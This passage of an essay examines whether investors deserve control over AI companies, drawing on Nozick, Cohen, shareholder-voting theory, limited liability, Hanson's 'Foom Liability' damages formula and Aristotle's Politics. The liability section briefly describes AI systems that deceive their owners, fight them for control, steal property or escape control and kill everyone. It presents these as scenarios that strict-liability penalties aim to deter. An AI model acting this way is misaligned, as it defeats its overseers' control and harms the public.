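Under Nozick's second principle, an investor gets only the rights that an AI company transferred, even if the company's title to its models is perfect. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic but no claim to a general vote, because its stock is nonvoting. Investors who funded OpenAI on capped terms had no claim to returns above the cap. If everyone with a right to object later agrees to lift a cap, the investors acquire a larger right from that agreement, which does not show that they were owed it before.

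The same principle protects the control that Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold. The trust does not intrude on investors' property, because they either bought into the company when the trust already had that power or agreed to its having it.

An investor might complain that the company offered no better terms. Nozick would say that a choice isn't forced just because the options are unattractive. This answer applies well to large investors, who could have kept their money or invested it elsewhere. But if the company lied about what it was selling, the transfer was unjust, and the investor could demand compensation or perhaps the rights the company had promised.

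The company's title may also be flawed. On Nozick's theory, Anthropic's settlement over pirated books is an attempt at rectification. Nozick leaves open how far back rectification should go and what innocent beneficiaries owe. Those beneficiaries would include anyone who bought the stock in good faith.

### Changing the rules after the sale

Investors have a much stronger case against losing rights they have already bought. Suppose a legislature cancelled the votes on existing Class A shares, or moved Amazon's claim on profits to a public fund without paying for it. The investors could object that the state had waited to see which investments succeeded and then changed the rules for the winners, while those who backed failed companies got nothing back. This would be retroactive confiscation, unfair even to investors who did nothing to deserve their gains.

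Morris Cohen, an American legal philosopher and a critic of unlimited property, accepted much of this reasoning. In *Property and Sovereignty*, Cohen (1927) argues that continued possession creates expectations, and that "only a very poor morality" would ignore the hardship of frustrating them. Existing property should therefore be left in place until someone shows that changing it is worthwhile. Frequent changes would also discourage people from starting anything new.

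Bostrom makes a more practical case for protecting investors. Laws and habits that protect property are well established and may hold up better under pressure than an institution invented for AGI. If powerful people in many countries own shares, they have a reason to oppose anyone who tries to seize the company. Bostrom therefore wants governments to promise not to nationalise an AGI company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

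Under the same proposal, the government could still block an unsafe product or halt development until the company met safety standards. So even a plan designed to reassure investors does not give them the final decision on a release. The promise about taxes is riskier because it would constrain later governments just when they might learn that one company had captured much of the economy's income.

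Property has always been subject to taxes and regulation. Someone who buys stock in a drug company knows that regulators may reject its next drug, and a rejection is not confiscation, even if it halves the stock's price. Investors in AI companies have had similar warning that governments might regulate what the companies release. If a new safety rule is passed, they keep their shares, votes and claims on profits, though all three may become less valuable.

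Cohen argues that a state can sometimes justly take property without paying for it. His examples are Prohibition in the United States, which cost brewers and distillers many millions of dollars, and the abolition of noblemen's tax exemptions without compensation. He thinks compensation is usually wise because it preserves people's sense of security, but says no absolute principle requires it. He admits he has no theory of where to draw the line, so his examples show that uncompensated losses can be just, but not how to tell which ones are.

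Nozick would reject most of this. He argues that taxing earnings from labour is on a par with forced labour, because taking the pay for five hours' work is like taking the five hours. The argument is less persuasive when applied to a rise in a stock's price, which may require no work from its owner, though Nozick also objects to seizing profits.

Investors who adopt Nozick's view face a problem because, as Nye points out, governments paid for much AI research with taxes beyond what a minimal state would need. If those taxes were wrongful takings, the people who paid them are owed restitution, possibly from those who have gained most from AI. If the taxes were legitimate, it is hard to see why a tax on AI profits would not be.

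### Cohen on ownership as power

Cohen argues that owning productive assets gives the owner power over other people. The traditional legal distinction between property, which is rule over things, and sovereignty, which is rule over people, therefore does not hold for these assets. A property right is a relation between an owner and other people, and its core is the right to exclude them from the thing owned. If they need that thing to live, they have to do what the owner wants in order to get it. A medieval lord ruled his tenants because he owned the land. A modern factory owner has similar power over people who need work, although wages and rent make it harder to see.

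Owners also have something like a power to tax. When a court allows a gas company a 6 percent return on its investment, it assigns the company part of what other people will produce. Manufacturers can limit what people can buy, and bankers influence what gets built by deciding where to lend. Cohen concludes that large owners should have to justify their power as governments do, and should have positive duties to the public. A landlord, for example, has to light the halls and provide a fire escape. Cohen does not conclude that private property is wrong, since every society needs some form of government.

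AI companies fit Cohen's description well. A company that owns a widely used model can decide which businesses may build on it and which tasks it won't help with. If AI does much of the work in an economy, the owner's income starts to look like Cohen's tax on future production.

A libertarian can reply that people are free not to deal with an AI company. Nobody has to use Claude or work for Anthropic, and a business that dislikes the company's terms can go to a competitor. Unlike a government collecting taxes, the company threatens nobody with prison. For Nozick, this threat of force distinguishes taxation from ordinary limits on a person's choices. The reply has weight while several companies sell similar models, because people's freedom to leave restrains each of them.

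But the value of being free to refuse an offer depends on the alternatives. Amazon could turn down nonvoting stock and remain one of the richest companies in the world, while Cohen's steelworker could go hungry after turning down a job. Nozick partly concedes this point in the case of the last water hole. The reply also doesn't apply to people who never received an offer. A translator can boycott every AI company and still lose work when clients switch to AI, and a hospital can be attacked with a model it has never used. As Nozick says, competition is not usually an injustice, but the translator and the hospital are subject to the owner's decisions even if they never deal with the owner.

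*Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience* agrees with Cohen that property and political order are both power over people, but adds that what owners want from the state depends on whom they are dealing with. They want its help against strangers and in enforcing their bargains, but want it kept at a distance in dealings with neighbours and people who share the property. An AI company similarly relies on publicly funded police and courts to stop outsiders from stealing its model weights, so it cannot consistently treat its control as a purely private matter.

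*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) contrasts a person's ownership of their own body, which mainly concerns that person, with ownership of external things, which imposes a duty on everyone else to keep off them. The paper argues that everyone has some claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, although other considerations can outweigh it. A claim to a share of the benefits would not by itself give the public control of any company.

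### Autonomous AI without an owner

Some AI agents may come to operate without supervision. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a program that gathers news, sends out a newsletter, collects subscriptions and pays its own server bills. If the records of who owned it disappeared, it could keep running. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly suggests that nobody owns agents that other agents create without instructions, and worries that people will disown their AI to avoid taxes while still benefiting from its services.

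Fagan thinks ordinary property law can deal with AI agents whether or not they can be traced to a creator. If an agent is traceable, accession should apply, under which the owner of a thing also owns what comes from it, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. An untraceable agent running on a cloud provider's servers should go to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it. When capturing an agent costs more than the agent is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

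These rules give investors little. Under accession, an agent that Claude created would belong to Anthropic, and shareholders would have only their usual rights in the company. If the agent became untraceable, whoever captured it would own it, even if Anthropic's investors had paid for all the work behind it. Fagan defends the rules because they encourage investment and make someone responsible for taxes and damage, not because the owner contributed most.

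Giving ownership of an AI agent to whoever first takes possession of it is dangerous when the agent is powerful. The first person to break its encryption may be a criminal, and someone skilled at capturing software won't necessarily use it with good judgement. A bounty could avoid this danger by requiring the captor to hand the agent over or shut it down. For harmful systems, this seems better than letting the captor own the agent.

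### AI with moral status

Property arguments depend on AI systems being the kind of thing people can own. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) recounts that Roman law treated slaves as property, so legal ownership does not show that ownership is morally acceptable. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI companies' property claims no more count against AI personhood than slave-owners' claims counted against the personhood of enslaved people. This is logically correct, but it does not show that any AI system is a person.

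Philosophers disagree about what would show that an AI system is a person. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems could in principle count as persons under Rawls's political conception of the person even if they could not feel anything. Many people would see that as a reason to reject the conception. A system might also matter morally without being a person. The law treats most animals as property but still requires humane treatment, and similar rules for AI would limit what owners could do with a system but would not end their ownership. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a proposal by Salib and Goldstein to give AI systems economic rights like those of companies, which can make contracts and own property.

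If a system turned out to be a person, investors could not appeal to Nozick to keep it, because his theory rules out owning other people without their consent. They might still ask for compensation. Cohen considered the same request from slave-owners after abolition and agreed with Ralph Waldo Emerson that the slaves should be compensated first.

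## Risk that investors bear and risk that they impose

Investors who cannot show that they deserve control, or that they bought it, can still argue that control should go to whoever loses most from bad decisions. Economists usually explain shareholder voting this way. The explanation assumes that shareholders bear most of the consequences of what their company does, which is roughly true of a furniture maker but may be far from true of a company that builds advanced AI.

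### Why shareholders get the vote

A company depends on contracts with its employees, lenders, suppliers and customers. These contracts can't cover every decision the company might face, so somebody has to make the decisions they leave open.

The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel gave the best-known argument for giving control to shareholders. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year and owes $80 million of it to employees and lenders. The shareholders, as residual claimants, get the other $20 million. They gain the full $10 million if a good decision raises earnings to $110 million, and lose the same amount if a bad one cuts earnings to $90 million. The employees and lenders get $80 million either way, so they have little reason to back a promising but uncertain product. They would not share in its success and might go unpaid if it failed. *The Win-Win That Wasn't* (Kovvali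 and Strine, 2023) quotes Easterbrook and Fischel's conclusion that shareholders have the right incentives because they "receive most of the marginal gains and incur most of the marginal costs".

Being last in line also gives shareholders a reason to watch the managers. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, argue that lenders can monitor managers less closely because the shareholders' money absorbs the first losses. But they admit that someone with small stakes in many companies lacks the expertise and incentive to monitor any one of them. Such shareholders mostly respond to bad management by selling, which lowers the share price until somebody can buy a large block of votes cheaply and replace the managers. Nobody can do this at Anthropic or Meta while the founders hold a majority of the votes. A defender of investor control would call this a reason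 to give outsiders more votes.

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, explains investor ownership differently in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). Any group that deals with a company could own it, as farmers own many dairy cooperatives and lawyers own their firms. Hansmann argues that ownership tends to go to whichever group keeps the combined costs of contracting and governing lowest. Investors are good at governing together because nearly all of them want a higher return, whereas employees may disagree about pay, hours and which office to close. Investors in AI agree less than most investors do. For example, Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing capacity and competes with it, so it may want things that a pension fund does not.

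These arguments also support less control than some investors want. As the Cato Institute points out, the default rules of American corporate law let shareholders vote only to elect directors and to veto fundamental changes that the directors propose, such as mergers. A theory that explains this arrangement supports giving investors a say in who runs an AI company, but not a vote on whether to release a model.

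Investors in AI bear real risk. AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, as technology shares had in 2022, when the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost about a third of its value and the PHLX index of chip stocks lost about 36 percent. Shareholders bore those losses, and the fall in share prices did not reduce what the chip companies owed their lenders.

Rising interest rates caused much of the fall in share prices in 2022. Shareholders can lose money for reasons that no company controls, so a falling share price does not always mean that a company made bad decisions.

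### What workers and others put at stake

Groups other than common shareholders also gain or lose with a company's performance. *Corporate law and Residual Claimants* lists employees, creditors, suppliers, customers and the government, which collects more tax when a company does well. The paper concludes that the usual explanation of why only common shareholders vote does not fit the facts.

Blair and Stout (1999), in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, built a rival theory on the similar observation that many people besides shareholders make investments they cannot easily recover if they leave the company. An engineer might spend five years mastering software that no other employer uses. Shareholders with full control could then hold down her pay, because her skills are worth less elsewhere. If she expects this, she may not learn the software, which leaves everyone poorer.

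A contract cannot easily solve this problem, because nobody can say how much of a joint product each person made. If the parties fix their shares in advance, each can slack off and still collect their share. If they wait until the money arrives, they waste effort fighting over it. In Blair and Stout's solution, all of them, including shareholders, give control to a board that none of them commands. They call this board a mediating hierarchy, and they think it explains why American law gives directors of public companies so much freedom from shareholders.

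*Team Production Revisited* (2021) finds that team production theory still describes public companies well, although shareholders have gained considerable power since 1999. *The Normative Desirability of The Mediating Hierarch* (2015) accepts much of the description but objects that the theory does not adequately explain what standard the board should use when interests conflict. This gap is serious because directors who may balance everyone's interests as they see fit can defend almost any decision.

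The theory fits some people around an AI company better than others. Leading researchers have skills that rivals want, which is why OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten to leave for Microsoft in 2023. A small business that has designed its product around one company's model is more exposed, and so is a town that has paid for new power lines to serve a data centre. The town cannot move its power lines, whereas shareholders in a listed company can sell their stock, though perhaps at a loss.

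*Are Shareholders Entitled to the Residual?* goes further in denying that shareholders have any moral or market entitlement to a company's surplus. It argues that money is the same whoever supplies it, so competition among suppliers should leave them with almost no share of the profits. This argument is less convincing for frontier AI, where few investors can supply tens of billions of dollars and OpenAI has struggled to find enough who will. But while scarcity explains how investors can obtain good terms, it does not entitle them to the surplus.

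Even Blair and Stout's theory mainly protects people who take part in the company's work, and it offers much less to a stranger injured by the company's product.

### A good bet for investors and a bad one for society

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but no more. If a company does more damage than it can pay for, its victims bear the rest.

Suppose an investor puts $10 billion into an AI project that has a 50 percent chance of returning $100 billion and a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm to other people. On average:

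Investor: 0.5 × $100 billion − $10 billion = $40 billion gain

Society: $40 billion − 0.01 × $10,000 billion = $60 billion loss

The figure for society includes the investor's gain but not any benefit to customers beyond what they pay. If that benefit averaged more than $60 billion, the project would be worthwhile for society. The investor would go ahead either way, because neither that benefit nor the victims' losses affect the return.

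The victims might be able to take everything the company owns. If the disaster can happen only when the project has succeeded, they would get $100 billion, and the investor's expected gain would fall by $1 billion, to $39 billion. If the chance of disaster were between 0.4 and 40 percent, on average the investor would still come out ahead but society would lose.

The investor also has little reason to pay for safety. A $5 billion programme that halved the chance of disaster would save other people $50 billion on average and the investor $500 million, so an investor who cared only about money would refuse to fund it. Hansmann and Kraakman described both problems in 1991 in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. Limited liability leads companies to spend too little on precautions and draws too much money into hazardous industries, because a company can be worth owning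 even when its value to society is negative.

Easterbrook and Fischel acknowledge the problem but think critics exaggerate it, because lenders can charge a reckless company more interest and employees can ask it for higher pay. This reply is reasonable for people who deal with the company voluntarily and know the risks. But Easterbrook and Fischel concede that accident victims can hardly negotiate in advance. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be in that position.

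The case for shareholder control depends on shareholders bearing most of the costs of a decision, so it fails in this example, where the investor bears $1 billion of an expected $100 billion of harm. A trustee on a fixed salary would bear no more of the harm, but at least would not stand to gain $100 billion from taking the risk.

However, investors may have more at stake than their investment. Bostrom suggests that AGI could change the world so much that shareholders would care about how it affects them personally, as well as about its profits. In a catastrophe, someone who owns stock in thousands of companies would also lose money on their other holdings. But the investor in the example would have to bear nearly 40 percent of the total harm before the project looked like a bad investment, and even the largest funds own a far smaller share of the world.

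A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the investor too, which is a strong reason for caution. But some people would accept a 1 percent chance of death for a large enough fortune, and in doing so they would impose the same chance on billions of people who had not consented and would gain no fortune.

### Early investors and extinction risk

Some critics think that early investors in AI have already made a bet of this kind. Bostrom's 2025 paper favours letting companies with shareholders around the world develop AGI. In the discussion of the paper, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who proposed an early form of digital money, objected that this plan would legitimise huge returns, or extra influence over the future, for founders and early investors who had made "negative contributions to our civilizational trajectory". Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round,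 at a valuation of $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk of human extinction.

The returns are huge. Anthropic listed at 1,500 times the valuation Dai gives for that round, but an early investor's gain is smaller because the company has issued new stock since then.

Dai objects that if investors deserve rewards for the good their money does, as the argument from contribution holds, they should also answer for the danger it creates. They should answer for it even if no disaster follows, just as someone who drives through a village at 100 miles an hour wrongs the villagers even if nobody is hurt.

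It is much harder to show that any particular investor raised the risk. One participant in the discussion replied that Dai's money would have made no difference because many others were willing to invest. Another answered that early investors were harder to replace, and that Anthropic recruited much of its early staff because people known for their concern about safety seemed to endorse it. Anthropic's safety research may also have reduced the risk from other companies' systems. Nobody has a reliable way to add up these effects. But investors who deny blame because somebody else would have supplied the money cannot also claim credit for making the company possible.

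Bostrom asked in reply why AI investors should face a different standard from everyone else. Elsewhere in the economy, financial rewards have little to do with whether someone made human extinction more or less likely. Bostrom supports a presumption against retroactively confiscating the gains of people who invested under the existing rules, especially since prevailing norms favoured building more advanced AI. People who disapprove of those investors can give them less moral praise. Governments could also tax very large gains, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion or 1 percent of GDP, though rates close to 100 percent would amount to confiscation.

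This is a good reply to anyone who wants to seize early investors' shares, but the proposed tax would do little. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, one of the largest, was worth around $200 billion at the listing. That is below both thresholds Bostrom offered as illustrations, $1 trillion and 1 percent of American GDP (roughly $300 billion), though a government could choose a lower one. If the investors did endanger everyone, less praise is also a small penalty.

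More importantly, the reply defends only what investors already own and doesn't support giving them further control. A presumption against confiscation also still allows governments to make companies pay for harm they cause in future. Another participant suggested that new liability rules of this kind might be enough to answer Dai.

### Making shareholders pay

Easterbrook and Fischel would also prefer this approach. They argue that society can deal with harmful companies by changing either the prices they face or how they are governed, and that changing governance makes companies worse at producing wealth. On this view, shareholders should stay in charge, but the company should pay for the damage it does. An investor who had to cover the full $10 trillion in the example would expect to lose $60 billion, the same as society, and would turn the project down.

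Kovvali and Strine object that this assumes governments will set the right prices. Strine was chief justice of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. They argue that companies have spent shareholders' money to weaken rules meant to protect everyone else. They cite a study which found that 25 percent of the rise in the value of American stocks between 1989 and 2017 came from economic growth, while 44 percent came from shifting rewards to shareholders, mainly from workers. The study does not show that lobbying caused the shift, but AI investors would have a reason to lobby against a rule that could cost them trillions.

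Hansmann and Kraakman propose removing limited liability for harm to people who never agreed to the risk. Shareholders would owe any unpaid damages in proportion to their shares. If Anthropic caused $10 trillion of harm and could pay only $100 billion, Amazon, with 14.6 percent of the shares, would owe about $1.4 trillion, nearly as much as Anthropic was worth at its listing.

The proposal has precedents. From 1849 to 1931, California made shareholders liable for their portion of corporate debts, evidently without crippling its economy. Until the 1930s, most states made bank shareholders pay extra money if their bank failed, under a rule called double liability. Hansmann and Kraakman would apply their rule only to future claims, perhaps after a two-year delay, so investors who disliked it could sell first.

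Easterbrook and Fischel reply that limited liability lets people spread their money across many companies. Without it, each additional stock could expose its owner to another risk of ruin, so people would hold fewer stocks, and companies would avoid some risky projects that would do more good than harm. Proportional liability weakens this objection, since someone with a millionth of the shares would owe only a millionth of the unpaid damages. A greater difficulty is that shareholders may owe more than they can pay. A person can declare bankruptcy, and a corporate shareholder such as Amazon cannot pay more than it has unless its own shareholders are liable too.

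The table applies several rules to the example. It assumes that the disaster can happen only if the project succeeds and that insurance costs exactly what the insurer expects to pay out. If the project goes ahead, it costs society $60 billion on average under every rule.

| Rule | Most that victims could collect | Investor's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability, with the profits already paid out | Nothing | $40 billion |
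| Limited liability, with the profits still in the company | $100 billion | $39 billion |
| Double liability | $110 billion | $38.9 billion |
| Limited liability with $100 billion of insurance | $200 billion | $38 billion |
| Unlimited liability for an investor who can pay in full | $10 trillion | −$60 billion |

Only the last rule would stop the investor, and no investor has $10 trillion.

### Penalties for near misses

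Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains why ordinary damages don't work for very large harms. Once the possible harm exceeds a company's assets and insurance, any increase costs the company nothing. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts its developer, leaving most of the damage unpaid. He proposes punitive damages, which exceed the harm in the case before the court. A court could impose them after a smaller accident that might have been a catastrophe, while the company can still pay.

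The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a formula for such penalties in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson reasons that for every disaster like this there should be many near misses, in which the system tries to deceive its owners or resist them but fails. Liability would be strict, meaning that the owner pays even after taking reasonable care, as the law already requires of people who use dynamite or keep tigers. The damages would be

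*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

where *H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose, with *M* above zero and *F* above one. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The AI might have been improving itself, acting as an agent, working across a wide range of tasks, deceiving people intentionally, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control or stealing other people's property, or its owners might have monitored it negligently.

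Suppose lawmakers set *M* at $1 billion and *F* at 2, and a poorly monitored AI agent deceives its owners and steals $10 million. If four of the signs are present, the owners owe ($1 billion + $10 million) × 2⁴, or about $16 billion. With all eight, they would owe about $259 billion. Because of *M*, even a near miss that hurt almost nobody would be expensive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, said he could see the rules helping if countries enforced them worldwide.

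Such penalties can improve safety even when they are too small to stop a bad project. In the earlier example, suppose there is also a 20 percent chance of a near miss, after which a court takes the whole $100 billion. The investor's expected gain falls from $39 billion to $19 billion, but it is still positive, so the project goes ahead. If the $5 billion safety programme halves the chance of a near miss as well as the chance of disaster, it now raises the investor's expected gain to $24.5 billion. The investor therefore pays for it, and society's expected loss from the harm and the project's costs falls from $60 billion to $15 billion.

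This result depends on near misses being more common than disasters and on courts recognising them. A system that hid its intentions well might give no warning. American courts have also been reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the harm, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, which adds that having to prove malice or recklessness makes these damages a poor deterrent. The institute's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends expanding punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure, along with strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. It also recommends easing the rules for technologies that prove safer, as self-driving cars may.

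### Compulsory insurance and the insurer's claim

Hanson would also make anyone at substantial risk of liability prove that they could pay, usually by buying insurance. *Foom Liability*, a response with the same title, first describes the idea as almost a total ban on AGI but concludes that it is preferable to a pause in research. It suggests requiring the most ambitious AI laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, arguing that whoever has to pay will study the risks more carefully than politicians would.

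A requirement of that size could cover many serious accidents, but $100 billion is only 1 percent of the harm in the example. The investor would need to buy nearly $4 trillion of cover before the premium used up the expected gain. Hansmann and Kraakman add that regulators rarely know enough to set the right amount, especially when technology changes quickly, and tend to choose a minimum that suits the smallest and safest companies. Companies also find ways to avoid liability. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. An AI company might similarly put its riskiest products in a subsidiary with few assets.

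Easterbrook and Fischel ask, "who will insure the insurer?" If several AI companies made the same mistake, an insurer that covered them all might fail just when they needed it. The remaining losses would fall on the victims, or on taxpayers if the government stepped in.

Insurance would also change who can claim control on the basis of risk. An insurer that had promised to pay $1 trillion after a disaster would have more to lose from a dangerous release than shareholders with $10 billion at stake. By Easterbrook and Fischel's reasoning, the insurer should have a say in the release, and it could demand one as a condition of the policy. But an insurer gains nothing from a successful product and might block releases that would do far more good than harm. Where the possible losses exceed what any insurer could pay, the public bears most of the risk and may also receive many of the benefits, so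 a public authority has a stronger risk-based claim to control than either the insurer or the shareholders.

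## The common good and Aristotle's test of wealth as a claim to rule

Rich citizens in ancient Greek cities claimed power based on how much they had contributed, rather than how much they stood to lose. Aristotle responds to their argument in *Politics*, a study of government from the fourth century BC. His answer depends on the common good, meaning the shared interests that a community's institutions exist to serve. He agrees that whoever contributes most to a joint undertaking should have the largest share in it, but he disagrees with the rich about what counts as a contribution.

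### The partner who paid ninety-nine minae

In the ninth chapter of Book III, Aristotle considers the case for oligarchy, or rule by the wealthy. Its supporters think of a city as something like a business partnership. If one partner contributes one mina of silver and the other contributes ninety-nine, it would be unjust for them to divide the money or the profits equally. By the same reasoning, they argue, citizens who own more should have more power.

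The comparison relies on a rule of proportion that Aristotle himself accepts:

share of *A* / share of *B* = merit of *A* / merit of *B*

If merit is the amount paid in, two partners who contribute 99 and 1 should receive shares of 99 to 1. Everyone agrees that equals should receive equal shares, but they disagree about what makes people equal. The rich think their superior wealth makes them superior in everything, while democrats think being equally free by birth makes people equal in everything. Aristotle remarks that most people are bad judges in their own case.

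Aristotle grants that the oligarchs would be right if people had formed the city for the sake of wealth. But he thinks a city exists so that its members can live well, which takes more than trade and protection. The Etruscans and Carthaginians had commercial treaties and had promised not to wrong each other, yet they were not fellow citizens. Corinth and Megara would not become one city even if their walls touched. He concludes that the largest share of power should go to those who contribute most to living well. A rich citizen may contribute less than a poorer one who has more political virtue, which is roughly the character and judgement that governing requires.

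Aristotle's reply to the oligarchs requires only that the state have some purpose other than wealth, so it works even if one doubts, as many modern readers do, that a state should try to make its citizens good. If a state exists to keep people safe and free, the largest taxpayer has helped to pay for that, but may still be a poor choice to command the police.

According to the philosopher David Keyt, Aristotle's distributive justice is mainly about political authority and only secondarily about wealth. This helps investors in one respect, because it treats power as something people can deserve. Aristotle accepts that power can reward a contribution, so to reject the oligarchs' claim he has to show that money is the wrong kind of contribution.

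### Flutes and the richest citizen

Aristotle illustrates this in the twelfth chapter with flute players. If several are equally skilled, there is no reason to give the better flutes to those from better families, since their birth will not make them play any better. Even if good birth is worth more than musical skill, the best flute should go to the best player. Aristotle would count wealth or birth only if it improved the playing.

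Aristotle has a reply to an oligarch who might say that a huge advantage in wealth should outweigh a small deficit in skill. If height counted towards political office at all, he argues, a large enough advantage in height would outweigh an advantage in virtue. Likewise, if investing $10 billion rather than $1 billion gives someone a better claim to decide what an AI system should refuse to do, whatever their judgement, then some still larger sum would make up for knowing nothing about the subject.

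In the thirteenth chapter, Aristotle adds that if wealth gives a right to rule, one person richer than all the others should rule them. Most oligarchs would have disliked this conclusion, since they wanted power for their whole class. An investor who is content to outvote small shareholders might similarly object when a foreign government's investment fund offers the company ten times what the investor put in.

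This objection is not decisive, because a consistent oligarch could accept the richest person's rule. Aristotle accepts a similar conclusion about virtue. If one person's virtue and political ability were beyond comparison with everyone else's, he thinks the others should gladly obey that person as king for life. Admirers of a founder or investor might claim this exception for them, but they would have to show that the person has outstanding virtue, and a fortune is no evidence of that. Aristotle notes that democratic cities temporarily banished people who became too powerful through wealth or influence. He sees some justice in the practice but would prefer a constitution that never needed it. Sam Altman testified that no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions, a principle that would exclude even Aristotle's virtuous king.

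### What wealth does earn

Aristotle thinks wealth gives the rich some claim to office, because such claims must rest on something a city needs, and a city needs taxpayers. He adds that the rich own more of the land and are generally more reliable in contracts, though he gives no evidence for their reliability. But a city also needs free people to exist, and justice and courage to exist well. He concludes that the free-born and the virtuous have claims too, and that no single group's claim is strictly right.

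Capital is likewise one of several things AI developers need. Aristotle's concession would support giving investors some voice, but not the power to overrule everyone else.

Some of that voice may rest on prudence rather than justice. Risse (2001), in *The Virtuous Group*, points out that Aristotle looks for ways to accommodate every group that claims power, including people with military strength, who may have no just claim but whom it would be unwise to ignore. A company that depends on further investment has a similar reason to listen to its investors.

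### The many as payers and judges

Aristotle also uses the oligarchs' argument against them by noting that the many may together be richer than the few. Risse observes that it matters a great deal who can claim power based on wealth. If groups can claim it as well as individuals, ordinary citizens may have the stronger claim. The $141 billion that Anthropic raised before its listing, for example, is less than half of one percent of what the American economy produces in a year.

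An investor can fairly answer that the claim to control rests on the money people paid into the company, not on their total wealth. The partner who paid ninety-nine minae likewise based his claim only on what he had put in. The argument therefore works against someone who thinks the rich should rule because they are rich. To answer investors in a particular company, the public would have to point to what it paid for, such as the research behind the technology.

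In the eleventh chapter, Aristotle similarly argues that ordinary citizens may judge better together than a few excellent ones. A feast to which many people contribute can be better than a dinner that one person pays for, and an audience may judge music better than any single listener because different people notice different parts of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* compares this argument to the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, more often than an expert who is right 90 percent of the time. But if each voter has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time.

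The benefit also disappears if one person holds most of the votes. If one of a company's million shareholders has 51 percent of the votes, the company's decisions will be right exactly as often as that shareholder is.

Aristotle does not trust every crowd, and says that if the argument held for some crowds, it would hold equally well for animals. He recommends only that the people elect officials and hold them to account, as the lawgiver Solon had arranged in Athens, without individually holding the highest offices.

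Aristotle considers the objection that only a doctor can tell whether another doctor has treated a patient well, so experts should choose and judge officials. One of his answers is that the maker of a thing is not always its best judge. The person who lives in a house is "even a better judge than the builder", and a guest judges a feast better than the cook does.

This is a good reason to ask the people who live with an AI system how it affects them. A teacher may notice that pupils have stopped learning to write long before the developer does. Investors, as investors, have neither built the house nor lived in it, so the argument gives them no special standing. The argument has limits, because someone who lives in a house can tell that the kitchen is too small but not that the wiring will start a fire. Similarly, the public can judge harms it has experienced better than dangers nobody has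 yet seen, which call for experts. Cities send inspectors to check the wiring rather than leaving the decision to the bank that financed the house.

### Disagreements about the argument and whom it excludes

Scholars disagree about how much the eleventh chapter can support. In *Aristotle's multitude*, Waldron (2009) deliberately exaggerates the chapter's importance because he thinks democratic theorists have neglected it. Risse complains that Waldron and others do not explain how an assembly produces wisdom that its members lack individually.

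Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, reads Aristotle's crowd as modelled on citizen-soldiers, who make better decisions about particular policies because their separate votes pool their experience, even without discussion. *Aristotle’s “Certain Kind of Multitude”* (2015) also emphasises military service, arguing that it develops the virtue and practical understanding that citizens need. If these readings are right, the argument favours a public with relevant experience, not just any large group. Hatzistavrou also notes a conflict within the chapter. Aristotle later compares the many to impure food that is wholesome only when mixed with pure food, which implies that they need better citizens to guide them.

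Scholars also dispute whether these chapters are mainly about justice. Lockwood (2022), in *The state of research on Aristotle's Politics*, reports that Eckart Schütrumpf denies that distributive justice plays an important role in the *Politics*. If Schütrumpf is right, Aristotle is a less useful authority on desert, but the strength of his reply to the oligarchs doesn't depend on why he wrote it.

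Interpretations of Aristotle range from radical democrat to prejudiced oligarch. Lundgren (2011) argues in *People Power* that Aristotle was not a democrat, but that his arguments support the many more than the few.

Aristotle's term "the many", Risse notes, leaves out slaves, resident foreigners and visitors. Aristotle claimed that some people were natural slaves because they could not deliberate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he gave no evidence for this. He also held that women needed men to direct them. Even for citizens, it is unclear whether he thought the common good protected each person's interests or only those of the city as a whole.

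Someone could keep the argument about purposes without these prejudices, but the prejudices reveal a gap in it. Even if we know who contributes most to a community, we still don't know what the community owes to people it rules but does not count as members. An AI company that weighed only the interests of its investors, staff and customers would leave out many of the people its decisions affect.

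### Vatican documents on AI and the common good

Catholic social teaching draws on Aristotle but extends the common good to everyone. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, states that AI should serve "the common good of the entire human family". It defines this good as the social conditions that help people reach their fulfilment. The note addresses who controls AI as well as who benefits from it. It warns that a few large companies might keep the value AI creates, so that the businesses using it gain nothing. Another passage, quoted in the National Catholic Reporter's *Vatican warns against AI being controlled by powerful companies*, objects to the concentration of power over AI in a few companies without clear accountability.

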